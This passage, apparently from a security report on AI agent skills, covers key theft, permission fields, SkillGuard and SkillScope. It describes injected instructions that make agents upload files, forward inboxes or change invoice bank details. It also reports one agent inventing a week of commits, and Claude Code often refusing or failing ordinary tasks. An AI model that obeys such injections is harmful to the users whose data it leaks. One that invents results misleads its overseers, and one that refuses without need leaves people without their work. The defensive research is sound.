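Suppose a thief copies example-books' private key on October 1 and the firm finds out on October 10. In between, he signs a version 1.1 that sends him a copy of every invoice, and the signature is valid. He can put 1.1 on a mirror with the key alone, but he also needs the firm's access token to publish it on ClawHub under the firm's name. A small publisher may keep both on one laptop. ClawHub's command-line tool saves its token in the user's home directory, where the signing tool skillsign also keeps private keys, so one malicious program could take both.

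Users whose installers accept any newer version with a valid signature will get the thief's release, but users who pinned the hash of 1.0 will not.

On October 10, the firm has to get people to stop accepting the key. This is revocation, and how well it works depends on how users came to trust the key:

- If users keep their own lists of trusted keys, each of them has to hear about the theft and remove the key.
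- If the key has a certificate, the issuer can publish a list of revoked certificates. A verifier has to fetch that list, and one that uses only files saved on the laptop won't notice the revocation.
- With Sigstore there is no long-lived key to revoke. The firm has to recover the account the thief used, and users have to reject whatever he signed in the meantime.

Rejecting everything the key ever signed would also invalidate the legitimate 1.0. To keep 1.0, users need evidence that its signature existed before October 1. The time of an entry in a public log is better evidence than a date written by the signer, because the thief can write any date but can't backdate a log entry.

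A signer can also stop being trustworthy without its key being stolen. The founders of example-books might sell the firm, along with its key and accounts, to someone who intends to use the customers' invoices differently. Nobody would be obliged to revoke anything at any point.

Registries mostly revoke listings and accounts. OpenClaw states that ClawHub can hide, quarantine or revoke a listing, cancel access tokens and ban a publisher. These measures stop new installations through ClawHub but don't remove files from laptops or other people's repositories. Jia and colleagues found copies of a known malicious skill called clawhub1 still in a GitHub repository. An installer could regularly compare the skills on a machine with a published list of withdrawn hashes, although a copy with one changed byte wouldn't match.

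### A web page that changes after review

The last case is a change to the web page of sending rules that invoice-mailer might read before each run. Suppose a reviewer approves the skill, and a month later whoever controls the page adds an instruction to send a copy of each invoice to another address. The key is still safe and 1.0 is still the right version. Pinning and waiting periods won't help, because there is no new release. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traces the June 2026 demonstration of this kind of attack to AIR Security's own report, *The Story of Skills*. No one has independently confirmed that report's figures, according to The Hacker News (2026).

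The same thing can happen even if the skill's author has no bad intent. If the mail service closed and let its domain name lapse, a stranger could register it, and the old instruction would then send every agent with the skill to the stranger's page. SiliconANGLE reported that AIR Security, which sells protection against such skills, counted 6.7 million installations of add-ons that draw instructions from unverified outside sources.

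A scanner can flag a skill's dependence on external content. On March 29, 2026, Snyk gave a warning to a skill that fetches web pages for the agent. The skill's skills.sh page, *web-content-fetcher* (2026), lists the reason as an "unverifiable external dependency" that could control the agent. But many useful skills read web pages, so a user who rejected every skill with this warning would lose some useful ones.

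If the sending rules rarely change, example-books can copy them into the folder, where the signature and any hash will cover them. The firm then has to publish a new version whenever the rules change, which reviewers can check. Alternatively, SKILL.md can give the page's expected hash, and a program can fetch the page and stop if the hash differs. The program has to compare the hashes before the agent reads the page, because the agent may follow a malicious instruction in it. Neither method suits information that has to be current, such as today's exchange rates. A skill that needs such information depends on whoever runs the page for as long as anyone uses the skill.

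## Permission lists in today's skill format

A user can have the right version of invoice-mailer from the right publisher and still not know what it may do on her laptop. The skill format has one field that addresses tool permissions, an optional header line called allowed-tools. In Claude Code, this field lists the tools the agent may use without asking her first. Despite the field's name, the agent may still use all the other tools.

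### Requests, grants and limits

A permission list can be a request, a grant or a limit, and all three can look identical in a file. A request lists what a skill needs and has no effect until a user or runtime acts on it. A grant gives permission in advance, so the runtime doesn't ask for it. A limit blocks anything not on the list.

Suppose a skill's header lists only a tool for reading files, and the agent then tries to run a shell command as well.

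| If the list is a | Reading a file | Running a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The runtime's usual rules apply | The usual rules apply |
| Grant | Goes ahead without a prompt | The usual rules apply |
| Limit | The usual rules apply | The runtime blocks it |

The effect of a mistake in the list also depends on whether the list is a grant, a limit or a request. Leaving a needed tool out of a grant causes an unnecessary prompt, while leaving it out of a limit stops the skill from working. An unnecessary entry in a request is mostly clutter, but in a grant it removes a prompt that might have caught a problem.

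The Agent Skills specification defines `allowed-tools` as a grant of permission, an optional list of tools that are "pre-approved to run", with a warning that support may vary between runtimes. Its example, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, pre-approves two families of shell commands and a tool for reading files. These names match Claude Code's tools, but the specification has no general list of valid names, so a runtime whose shell tool has a different name must translate or ignore them. Soon after the specification's release, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) called it "quite heavily under-specified" and cited this field as one example.

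The format has no better place to state what a skill needs. Its compatibility field takes up to 500 characters of free text, such as "Requires git, docker, jq, and access to the internet". The example-books skill could mention the mail key there, and a careful user might read it, but a program can't reliably check that sentence against what send.py does.

### How Claude Code applies the field

According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the manual page for skills in Claude Code, the advance permission starts when the user or the model invokes the skill and ends when the user sends the next message. The skill's instructions stay in the model's context, so the agent may keep following them, but it no longer has the advance permission. Invoking the skill again restores it.

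Tools that aren't on the list remain available under the user's normal settings. A skill also can't override a user's rule that Claude Code must refuse a command or always ask about it.

At least some skill authors publicly misread the allowed-tools field as a limit. One skill on the SkillsMP registry includes instructions on how to "restrict tool access using allowed-tools", with an example called safe-reader that is described as read-only and lists three tools for reading and searching files. In Claude Code today, safe-reader could still run a shell command or overwrite a file if the user's settings allowed it or the user approved the prompt.

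In Claude Code, a skill's author can use the disallowed-tools field to remove tools while the skill is active, until the user's next message. But this field isn't part of the standard, and Anthropic's website and Skills API reject an uploaded skill that contains it. An author who wants the limit therefore needs a second version of the skill, without the field, for those services. Because a dishonest author can leave the field out, a user who wants a dependable restriction has to put it in her own settings.

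The grant also applies in more places than it used to. In August 2026, Anthropic's documentation said that the allowed-tools of skills in a project's repository took effect only after the user accepted a dialog saying they trusted the folder. According to the current documentation, Claude Code applies the field even during a non-interactive run in a folder the user has never trusted. Anthropic advises people to review the allowed-tools of a repository's skills before starting Claude Code there, which is a lot to expect of a developer who has just copied a stranger's project to see whether it works. An organization can set Claude Code to ignore the field in personal and project skills and use only centrally managed rules.

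A reviewer could easily miss that allowed-tools can also approve commands that run before the model sees the skill's text. In Claude Code, SKILL.md can contain such commands, and the runtime replaces each one with its output. A skill that summarizes code changes can fetch the latest changes this way. These commands never prompt the user. Unless Claude Code is in auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, it stops loading the skill if a command lacks permission. An entry in the skill's own allowed-tools can grant that permission, so the same author can write the command and approve it. The user's refuse and ask rules still apply, and the disableSkillShellExecution setting turns the feature off for most skills.

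### invoice-mailer with the shell on its list

Suppose example-books adds one line to the header of invoice-mailer:

```
allowed-tools: Read Bash
```

Bash is the tool that runs shell commands. The firm adds it because step 3 runs send.py once per customer, and a user with 40 invoices doesn't want to approve 40 commands. When she asks the agent to send the month's invoices, it does so without prompting her for approval.

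However, the line covers every shell command in that turn, not only send.py. If the web page of sending rules includes an instruction to upload the whole invoices folder to another server, the agent can do so with the command-line program curl, and Claude Code won't prompt the user for approval. The agent would then be following a stranger's instruction under a permission that an honest publisher put in the header to save its customers some clicking.

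A narrower entry would be better. Claude Code lets authors name a script by its place in the skill's folder:

```
allowed-tools: Read Bash(python3 ${CLAUDE_SKILL_DIR}/scripts/send.py *)
```

The table compares the choices for a user who has no rules of her own and no sandbox. She is in Manual mode, where Claude Code prompts for approval before actions such as shell commands.

| Header | Agent runs send.py | Agent uploads a file with curl | send.py reads a private key |
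|---|---|---|---|
| No allowed-tools line | Prompt | Prompt | No further prompt |
| Only send.py pre-approved | No prompt | Prompt | No further prompt |
| All of Bash pre-approved | No prompt | No prompt | No further prompt |

The last column is the same in every row because Claude Code asks about the command that starts a script, not about each file the script opens. Once send.py is running, it can read whatever the user's account can read. Pandey and colleagues say of declarations in general that even an accurate list of tools can't establish the limits of what a script does. The user needs limits from the operating system to stop send.py from reading a private key.

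Removing the line from the header doesn't make invoice-mailer less capable, either. The user then gets 40 prompts, probably reads the first few, and approves the rest.

### Other runtimes

A publisher can't assume that the same header has the same effect elsewhere, since even Anthropic's own products have differed. Anthropic's Agent SDK is a library for building agents into other programs. In May 2026, the company's *Agent Skills in the SDK* stated that allowed-tools "does not apply" there and that developers should list approved tools in their own program instead. Anthropic had published the same note by October 2025, and its Chinese edition still included the note in July 2026.

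That information is now out of date. According to Anthropic's current documentation, developers can pre-approve tools for a personal or project skill with either the skill's allowed-tools line or the allowedTools option in their own program. The page gives no version number for the change, so a developer with an older copy of the library should test what it does.

The change matters most for programs that run unattended. On a laptop, the user usually gets a prompt when a permission is missing. In an SDK program with nobody to answer, the library denies any tool that isn't pre-approved, according to the older documentation, so a skill's grant can allow an action that would otherwise be refused. Suppose a company built a service in early 2026, approved only file reading, and relied on the note that skills couldn't add to the list. If it later upgrades the library and installs invoice-mailer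 with Bash in the header, the shell may become available without any change to the company's own code. The company can prevent this with the setting for centrally managed rules, which makes Claude Code ignore the skill's list. That setting also disables the allowedTools option, so the company has to move its own approvals into the managed rules.

The SDK also lets developers name the skills that the model may invoke, and it hides the others from the model. The hidden skills' files stay on disk, and an agent with a shell or a file-reading tool can still open them, although developers could mistake this option for a limit.

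OpenAI's Codex CLI appears to have tried a different approach. A code change titled *feat(skills): add permission profiles from openai.yaml metadata* reads a skill's permissions from a separate file, with entries for network access and for the folders that the skill may read and write. These categories describe invoice-mailer much better than tool names. The change only loads and translates the entries. According to its description, a later change would connect them to Codex's sandbox and add prompts before a skill's scripts run.

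### What 6,309 listings declare

Pandey and colleagues examined how many skills use the field and whether it matches what those skills can do. Between July 28 and August 25, 2026, they scanned 6,309 listings, 3,947 from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub. They chose listings from bands of popularity, measured by stars on SkillsMP and downloads on ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already get attention, and those that nobody seemed to use.

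A language model, usually Claude Haiku 4.5, read every file in each listing and noted which capabilities the contents pointed to. It found evidence of shell access in half of the listings, file reading in 35%, file writing and network access in 31% each, and access to credentials in 13%. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the study counts as elevated. Shell access matters most because an agent can usually use a shell to do most of the other things.

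These capabilities are not in themselves signs of malice. The invoice-mailer skill would be one of the 397 listings with access to both credentials and the network, because it needs a mail key and a mail server. A skill designed to steal credentials needs the same access. The study classified only 338 listings in all as malicious or suspicious.

The headers show little of this. Of the 6,061 listings with a parseable header, 770 (about one in eight) had an allowed-tools list. The study compared those 770 lists with the inferred capabilities in five categories, leaving out credentials and environment variables because skill authors have no way to declare them.

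| The list, compared with the inferred capabilities | Listings | Effect if the runtime treats it as a grant |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | 166 | No prompts for the tools the skill needs |
| Leaves something out | 300 | The user still gets prompts for what is missing |
| Includes something unneeded | 147 | Prompts disappear for a tool the skill doesn't need |
| Does both | 157 | Both of these |

In total, 457 of the 770 lists (59%) left something out, which Pandey and colleagues call understating. By this definition, an author who lists only Read because she wants users to approve each shell command is understating, even though she has used the field as the specification defines it and chosen the safer option. A short list does harm when a reviewer mistakes it for an inventory of everything the skill can do. The 304 lists with an unnecessary entry are more worrying in a runtime like Claude Code,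 because they remove approval prompts for no benefit.

Authors on ClawHub used the field more often than those on SkillsMP, in 17.7% of readable headers against 9.9%, but 88% of their lists left something out, compared with 31% on SkillsMP. The study doesn't establish why. ClawHub may have more skills that act and fewer that only give advice, and a skill that sends mail has more to leave out than a style guide that lists Read. The SkillsMP figure may also reflect the habits of relatively few people, since each publisher there contributed 4.1 listings on average, against 1.7 on ClawHub. One publisher accounts for 266 listings across the whole sample.

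The figure of 770 depends very little on the model's judgment, since anyone with the same listings could count the headers that contain allowed-tools, but the figure of 457 depends on it heavily. Metano Labs, where three of the five authors work, built the scanner and keeps its rubric and prompts private, and nobody outside has evaluated it. The authors read 140 harmless-looking listings in full and found no missed threats, but that tested the verdicts about malice, not the capability labels. They don't release the scan reports, so outsiders can't recheck the comparison. Because the sample isn't representative of either registry, one in eight is an estimate for moderately popular skills, not for skills in general.

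Running the skills offers only weak support. Among the listings that had a permission list, the researchers recorded 91 using at least one of the comparable capabilities in a sandbox, and 54 of those used one they hadn't declared. But a single session exercises few of a skill's features, and most listings had no control run without the skill. In the smaller group that did, the agent also used the shell in every control run, so recorded shell use doesn't show that the skill caused it.

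### Why Android apps asked for too much

Earlier studies comparing permission lists with behavior found the opposite. Pandey and colleagues cite Stowaway, a 2011 tool that measured how much more access Android apps requested than they used, and similar findings for browser extensions and Alexa voice skills. They attribute the difference to enforcement. An Android app couldn't use a permission it hadn't requested, whereas allowed-tools restricts nothing.

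Android developers had good reason to request a permission when in doubt. If they forgot to request network access, the app failed and users complained, whereas an unneeded request might put off a few cautious users but broke nothing. A skill author who forgets to list Bash loses almost nothing, because the agent can still run the script after a prompt. Omitting the whole permission list also saves the author some work, and most authors do omit it.

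Enforcement is probably only part of the explanation. In the 770 lists, authors tended to leave out shell and network access but include file reading that the skill didn't need. "Read" is the name of a tool and easy to type. The connection that send.py opens to the mail service has no tool name because it happens inside the script, so even a conscientious author may not think to list it. The comparison with Android is also slightly uneven, because an Android list was a statement of everything the app might use, which nobody has asked skill authors to provide.

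The history suggests that immediately enforcing allowed-tools as a limit would cause problems. The runtime would have to decide how to treat the 5,291 readable headers in the sample that have no list. If it blocked everything, most working skills would break, and if it allowed everything, an attacker could avoid the limit by deleting the line. After seeing a few skills fail, skill authors would probably start adding Bash to be safe. A useful limit needs categories that fit what skills do and a reason for authors to keep the list short. SkillGuard, a research framework, proposes its own permission categories for skills.

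### Proposals for new fields

Users and developers have asked for better categories in the GitHub repository where Agent Skills keeps the specification. Pandey and colleagues list four discussions there:

- 173, on declaring credentials
- 181, on declaring capabilities
- 251, on declaring required permissions
- 367, on a block for environment access

All four were open on August 28, 2026. The discussion on required permissions began as issue 249, which GitHub records as completed because it was moved to a discussion on March 16, not because a field was added. In October the specification still had the same six fields, none of them for credentials, environment variables or permissions.

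It is hard to predict when that might change. *Skills are infrastructure, and a new open-source artifact class*, from George Washington University's open-source office (GW OSPO), contrasts the skill format with MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. MCP belongs to a foundation with a governing board and a published process for changes. Anthropic remains the steward of the skill format, and people propose changes in discussion threads. A runtime can add its own fields without waiting for the format to change, as Claude Code already does, but other services reject headers that contain them.

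New fields would help even if no runtime enforced them. If invoice-mailer 1.0 had declared one credential and 1.0.1 declared two, an installer could show the user the extra one before updating. ClawHub's rule on declaring environment variables may not cover a copy of the skill outside ClawHub.

Such a field would still be the author's own request, and a malicious author wouldn't list a key he planned to steal. Pandey and colleagues suggest having a registry or an outside assessor derive the list from the skill's files instead, with evidence for each entry. For invoice-mailer, the assessor would note that send.py takes a key from an environment variable and contacts api.mail.example, whatever the header contained. The list would then no longer depend on the author's honesty, but an assessor can misread code, and the researchers didn't build or test such a system. It's also unclear whether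 a list would help users make better decisions, given how quickly people stop reading warnings.

### What the OWASP list takes for granted

OWASP, a foundation best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, published version 1.0 of an *Agentic Skills Top 10* in 2026. The list's categories include malicious skills, over-privileged skills and untrusted external instructions. Pandey and colleagues found that the version in its repository no longer matched the accompanying white paper.

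When they matched their findings to the list, 1,051 fell under over-privileged skills, more than under any other entry. They noticed that several of the list's remedies require a permission manifest, a machine-readable statement of the capabilities a skill needs, which a reviewer can inspect. The standard skill format has no such manifest. A reviewer who opens invoice-mailer to check whether it asks for too much finds only a name, a description, an author and a version. An allowed-tools line would show her which tools run without a prompt, but it wouldn't mention the mail key.

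She can still do the check, but she has to write the manifest first. That takes a few minutes for three short files, but it could take days for a skill with dozens of scripts and unpinned packages, and the manifest would describe only the version she had read.

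## Permission manifests that the runtime enforces

A reviewer's list of what invoice-mailer needs doesn't restrict the agent unless a program checks each action against the list before the agent takes it. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program. SkillGuard is research software modeled on Android's permission system, and it checks every tool call against the skill's manifest before the runtime carries out the call.

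SkillGuard is a script that runs through hooks, so it doesn't require changes to the runtime. Hooks are commands that the runtime runs at set moments, such as the start of a session or just before a tool call, and users can register them in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Because the runtime starts the script, a harmful skill can't skip the check just by persuading the model to ignore it. The skill could still tell the agent to change the hook settings, so it helps that SkillGuard requires a separate permission for installing a hook.

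### How a tool call becomes a permission check

A SkillGuard manifest is a JSON file of entries. Each entry names a capability, gives it an effect, and may add constraints.

Capability names don't depend on any runtime's tool names. A shell tool has the capability `shell.execute` whatever the runtime calls it, and each runtime needs only a short table that maps its tool names to capabilities. The capabilities fall into eight groups: storage, code repositories, network, execution, hardware, system settings, secrets, and the agent's environment, such as its other tools and policies.

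An entry's effect is allow, confirm or deny. With confirm, the user can approve the action once, approve it for the session, or refuse. Constraints narrow an entry, for example to files in the current workspace, to listed folders, or to commands that don't match a forbidden pattern. An approval for the session keeps the entry's constraints, so a user who approves reading one folder hasn't approved reading the rest of the disk.

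When the agent is about to use a tool, the check goes through these steps:

1. The hook passes the tool's name and input to SkillGuard.
2. SkillGuard translates them into a capability.
3. It looks for that capability in the session's permission list, which combines the workspace's defaults, the manifests of the loaded skills, and the approvals the user has given so far.
4. If an entry matches and its constraints fit the input, SkillGuard applies the entry's effect.
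5. If no entry fits, SkillGuard blocks the call.

The paper gives two conflicting rules for the last step. In one passage, the user decides whether to allow an undeclared capability, while in another, SkillGuard blocks it outright. The second rule is much safer, because under the first, one careless click is enough to let a harmful skill use the capability. Pan and colleagues used the second rule in their test.

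Shell commands need a further check, because one command can read files, install software and contact a server. After `shell.execute` passes, SkillGuard starts a second agent that can read but not write. This agent reads the command and any workspace scripts it refers to, then lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks each one against the session's list and blocks the command if the analysis fails.

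Pan and colleagues illustrate this with a skill for editing Word documents. An attacker adds a plausible instruction to back up the document with file_backup.py, which actually uploads it to the attacker's server. The agent has no obvious reason to refuse. But the second agent finds that the script sends data to the web, a capability the Word skill's manifest doesn't include, so SkillGuard blocks the command.

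The researchers also checked whether their vocabulary was broad enough. They took 20 skills from each of SkillsMP's 63 categories, 1,260 in all, and noted every file, service or other object that a skill's text told the agent to act on. Of the 1,408 objects they recorded, 1,407 fitted a category already in the vocabulary. This suggests the vocabulary is broad enough, though only 784 of the skills named any such object.

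### A manifest for invoice-mailer

The manifest below follows SkillGuard's format in simplified form. The name of the capability for secrets is a guess at the project's spelling.

```
{
  "skill_metadata": {"name": "invoice-mailer", "version": "1.0"},
  "permissions": [
    {"capability": "file.read", "effect": "allow",
     "constraints": {"resource_scope":
       ["~/invoices/outgoing", "~/skills/invoice-mailer"]}},
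    {"capability": "shell.execute", "effect": "confirm"},
    {"capability": "secrets.read", "effect": "allow"},
    {"capability": "web.post", "effect": "allow"},
    {"capability": "external_api.call", "effect": "allow"}
  ]
}
```

Suppose the user asks the agent to send the month's invoices, and the agent tries to run send.py for the first customer. SkillGuard translates the call into `shell.execute`, finds its entry in the manifest, and asks the user, who approves it for the session. The second agent then reads send.py and reports that the script uses a secret and sends data to a web service. The manifest allows both, so the command runs. Because the approval lasts for the session, the other 39 invoices go out without another prompt.

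Suppose someone has altered SKILL.md on a mirror to instruct the agent to read the user's private key at ~/.ssh/id_ed25519 "to sign the messages". The agent calls its file-reading tool. The manifest includes `file.read`, but the path is outside both listed folders, so SkillGuard blocks the call.

The protection is weaker if the altered instruction has a script read the key. The second agent improves on the standard allowed-tools field, which doesn't involve any inspection of the script, but it only predicts what the script will do. The hook runs before the command starts, and SkillGuard doesn't supervise the script's individual actions afterward. If send.py downloads more code and runs it, the second agent can at best notice the download. The second agent is also a language model reading text that an attacker may have written to mislead it. Only the operating system can firmly limit what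 a running script does.

The manifest also needs protection. If it sits in the skill's folder, whoever alters SKILL.md on a mirror can alter the manifest too. A signature over the whole folder would expose the change, or the user could keep her own copy of the manifest elsewhere. She also has to know that her runtime enforces the manifest. Li and colleagues warn that a restriction can work in the runtime where someone reviews a skill but have no effect in the one where people use it. Users are then worse informed than they would be without a declaration, because they falsely believe the restriction protects them.

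### The test with injected instructions

Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on 50 cases from SkillInject, a public set that pairs clean skills with copies containing a harmful instruction. Each case had two harmful versions, one where the instruction was obvious and one where it blended in with the rest of the skill, like the false backup step. The researchers ran each version on three runtimes, with and without SkillGuard, for 150 runs per condition. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged whether the attack had succeeded and whether the agent had completed the user's task.

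The table gives the number of successes without SkillGuard, then with it.

| Runtime and model | Attacks, blended in | Attacks, obvious | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 | 28 → 18 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 | 24 → 7 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| All three | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

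SkillGuard stopped about two in five of the blended attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and about half of the obvious ones. The results varied widely between agents. SkillGuard stopped most of the attacks that had succeeded on Codex CLI, but more than half of the blended attacks still worked on Gemini CLI. Claude Code had little room to improve because it often refused the suspicious step or stopped to ask. It also failed to finish many ordinary tasks, and some attacks probably failed for the same reason. All three agents ran small models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a stronger model would do with or without the manifest.

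The share of tasks that agents completed fell from 87.1% to 80.6%, and the entire loss was on Codex CLI. Pan and colleagues suggest that some manifests lacked a permission the agent needed there. The researchers measured this on skills with blended-in attacks, so the test doesn't show how often a manifest would interfere with a clean skill.

SkillGuard raised token use by 24.7% on average. Its effect on running time depended on how the agent reacted to a refusal. Codex CLI tended to make a new plan and took 92% longer, while Claude Code tended to give up and finished 43% sooner. In one case, a skill told the agent to create a missing code repository and push to a remote server. Without SkillGuard, the agent spent 1,184 seconds inventing a week of commits and summarizing them, whereas with SkillGuard it reported after 80 seconds that there was no repository to summarize.

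The most important limitation is that two of the researchers wrote the manifests themselves. They read each clean skill, sometimes ran it, and listed the permissions it needed, an average of 7.4 per skill. They then tested the harmful versions against these manifests. This is a fair model of an attacker who alters an honest publisher's skill but can't alter its manifest, but not of a publisher who intends harm from the start and writes the manifest to allow it. In the Word example, the attacker would only have had to add `web.post` to the manifest for the upload to go through. A careful user who read the manifest might wonder why a Word editor needs to send data to the web.

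An honest publisher may also request too many permissions, as Android developers did. The eight tasks lost on Codex CLI show why publishers would feel pressure to do so.

Pan and colleagues consider their results a lower bound on SkillGuard's protection, because their test approved every confirmation prompt for a declared permission and real users might refuse some. That is reasonable if SkillGuard blocks every undeclared capability. But one passage of the paper says that it prompts the user about undeclared capabilities instead. In that case, real users could be less protected than in the test, because they might approve actions that the test blocked.

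### Harm within the permitted actions

The attacks that got past SkillGuard mostly used permissions that the skill needed anyway. One attack was an instruction for an email skill to forward every message in the inbox to an outside address "for monitoring". Forwarding a message needs the same two capabilities as sending one, so SkillGuard could not use the manifest to distinguish the theft from normal use.

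In another case, the instruction told the agent to replace politically sensitive words in a Word document. The harm came from the replacement words, and the agent needed only the read and write access to the file that it needs for any edit.

Both failures could affect invoice-mailer. An instruction to send each invoice to a second address would pass every check in the manifest above. So would an instruction to change the bank details in each message, because the manifest covers sending data but not its content. For a business that emails invoices, changed bank details may be worse.

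### Limits on hosts and recipients

Pan and colleagues propose letting a manifest restrict network access to particular domains or web addresses. A proposal from OWASP, the foundation behind the list of skill risks, already has such a field. The example in OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0* allows one named server and denies all others. For invoice-mailer, the entry would look like this:

```
network:
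  allow:
    - api.mail.example
  deny: "*"
```

If the runtime enforced this entry, it would stop the agent from uploading the invoices folder to an attacker's server, and it would stop the false backup in the Word example. A hook can enforce the entry when a tool call contains the server's address. But a script can choose its server while it runs, so reliable enforcement also requires control over the script's network connections.

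Limiting which hosts a skill may contact would do little about the forwarded inbox, the case Pan and colleagues describe right before proposing the limit, because the forwarded messages presumably go through the same mail service as legitimate ones. Any service that lets its users send things to one another has this problem. For example, a skill that may contact a file-sharing site can upload to the user's account or to the attacker's, because both are on the same host.

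*Scan Before You Install* (2026) describes an attack in which a harmful instruction in a GitHub issue entered an agent's stored conversation history and later came back into its context. The agent had permission to read that history and to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. Each permission was reasonable, but granting both didn't mean the user had agreed to send her conversation history to a recipient named in somebody else's GitHub issue. Preventing this would require limiting who the agent can send messages to.

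For invoice-mailer, a recipient limit could require every address to be in the user's customer list. If the agent builds that list from addresses in the PDFs, an attacker who gets a false PDF into the folder can add an address. A list from the user's accounting system, which the skill can't change, would be much better. Even then, the skill could send one customer's invoice to another or put the wrong bank details in a message to the right person. To prevent the first error, the program would have to check that the address and the invoice belong to the same customer.

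Rules of this kind need more than a list of capabilities. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (2026) cites a system called VIGIL, which enforces rules about the order of actions, their arguments and the flow of values between them. The paper's own system, ClosureBound, addresses whether the code now running, including all its dependencies, is the code that received the permission.

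Recipient limits suit a skill with a narrow job but would be awkward for a general email assistant, whose users write to new people every day. For that assistant, asking the user about each new recipient may be the best available rule, despite the extra prompts.

### When the task decides what is excessive

A manifest has to permit everything a skill might legitimately do, but most requests need only some of those permissions. If the user asks which invoices are waiting to go out, invoice-mailer has no reason to contact the mail service, but the manifest still allows it to.

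*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines excess privilege relative to the user's request. Its example is a real skill called deep-work, which records periods of concentrated work and charts them. A request for the last seven days should involve reading local records and showing the chart. But the skill also tells the agent to send the report to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram, and to collect network settings and command history for sending. Sending the report would be appropriate if the user had asked to share it on Telegram, but not if they only wanted to see the chart.

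Under their definition, a sensitive action is excessive for a request if either of two things is true:

- The request doesn't authorize the action.
- The agent can complete the task without the action.

SkillScope looks for such actions in three stages. It first builds a graph of the steps in SKILL.md and the operations in the scripts, showing which steps lead to which others. A language model marks the steps that don't clearly fit the skill's stated purpose. SkillScope then writes realistic requests that would lead an agent to each marked step. It runs the skill twice for each request, once as published and once with the step removed. A model judges whether the request authorized the action and whether the second run still did what the user wanted.

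Because of the second run, the method doesn't rely only on a model's opinion of a skill's text. When Wu and colleagues replaced the two runs with a model's judgment of necessity, the F1 score, a combined measure of false alarms and missed cases, fell from 94.53% to 79.22%. On 200 skills that people had labeled, the full method found 95 of the 100 with excessive actions and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 100.

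The necessity test could flag safeguards as unnecessary, though. Suppose invoice-mailer looks up each customer in the address book before sending, to catch a wrong email address. If every address in the trial is correct, removing the lookup doesn't change the result, and SkillScope might flag this access to personal data as unnecessary. A person reviewing the finding would probably see why the lookup is there.

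Wu and colleagues also ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found excessive actions in 6,590, just under 10%. A manual check confirmed about 94% of a sample of these findings. Of the 6,590 skills, 5,541 involved plain-language instructions and 1,498 involved scripts; some involved both. Many of these skills may have honest authors, because an instruction to collect "sufficient context" can make an agent read more than a request requires.

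SkillScope can then rewrite a skill so that the excessive action happens only when the request calls for it. In deep-work, for example, it would add a condition so that the Telegram step runs only if the user has asked to send the report there. In the 200-skill test, cases in which a skill took an excessive action for a request fell from 472 to 54, or by 88.56%. The rewritten skills still completed all 249 legitimate tasks. Deleting the excessive actions instead left only 144 of those tasks working, because some requests needed them.

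The condition that Wu and colleagues describe as enforced is another sentence in SKILL.md, so it works only if the model follows it. They report that agents sometimes missed a condition when the surrounding instructions were complicated. A harmful instruction on a web page could also tell the agent to ignore the condition. SkillGuard's hook is harder to bypass, but it applies the same manifest to every request. A system could combine the two approaches by using a model to work out which permissions the current request needs and giving only those to the hook, though the model could still misinterpret the request.

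Rewriting a skill also changes its files, so the publisher's signature no longer matches. Whoever runs SkillScope, such as a registry, would have to sign the new version, and users would have to trust those changes as well as the publisher's work.

### When there is no smallest set of permissions

The advice to give a skill the least privilege it needs assumes that one sufficient set of permissions is smaller than all the others. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, tested this assumption on the tables that Microsoft and Google publish to show which operations each permission allows in their online services.

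Xu considers one set of permissions smaller than another if the second allows everything the first does and more. A set is minimal for a task if it is sufficient and no smaller set is. Difficulty arises when a task has two minimal sets, each allowing something the other doesn't.

Reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is one such task. Two permissions are minimal for it:

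| Permission | Operations allowed | Services reached | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

Neither permission is smaller in Xu's sense. A company worried about leaks might prefer the first because it reaches fewer services, while one worried about damage to its data might prefer the second.

Xu found no unique smallest set of permissions for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks, depending on the type of access, in Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's workplace services. For Google the figure was 3.2%, probably because its permissions are more finely divided. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these figures aren't estimates of how often a working agent meets the problem. A similar check of 1,500 tasks from other companies' interface descriptions found no cases, but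 those descriptions mostly record how a program logs in rather than how much it may do.

Simple risk ratings aren't enough to choose between permissions. Microsoft rates most permissions from 1 to 4. One task that involves granting access to other programs has two minimal permissions, both rated 4, but one reaches 355 endpoints (addresses to which a program can send requests) and the other reaches 11.

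Xu also gave six leading models tasks and asked them to choose the permissions that granted the least extra authority. They picked a minimal set in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures of risk and better on at least one. The measures were the number of operations, the number that change something, the number of services, and whether the set reached administrative functions. So a model that writes a manifest may avoid plainly excessive permissions but still choose poorly among the rest.

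In a separate test where all the options were minimal, telling the models how many operations each option allowed raised the share that chose the narrowest from 54.6% to 79.9%. People would probably benefit from the same information. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. For a skill like invoice-mailer, an installer could offer either access to one mailbox with the right to delete or read-only access to several, and explain in a sentence what each would expose. This takes more of the user's attention than a single prompt, so it makes most sense when an administrator is choosing for a whole company.

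### Skills that are harmless alone

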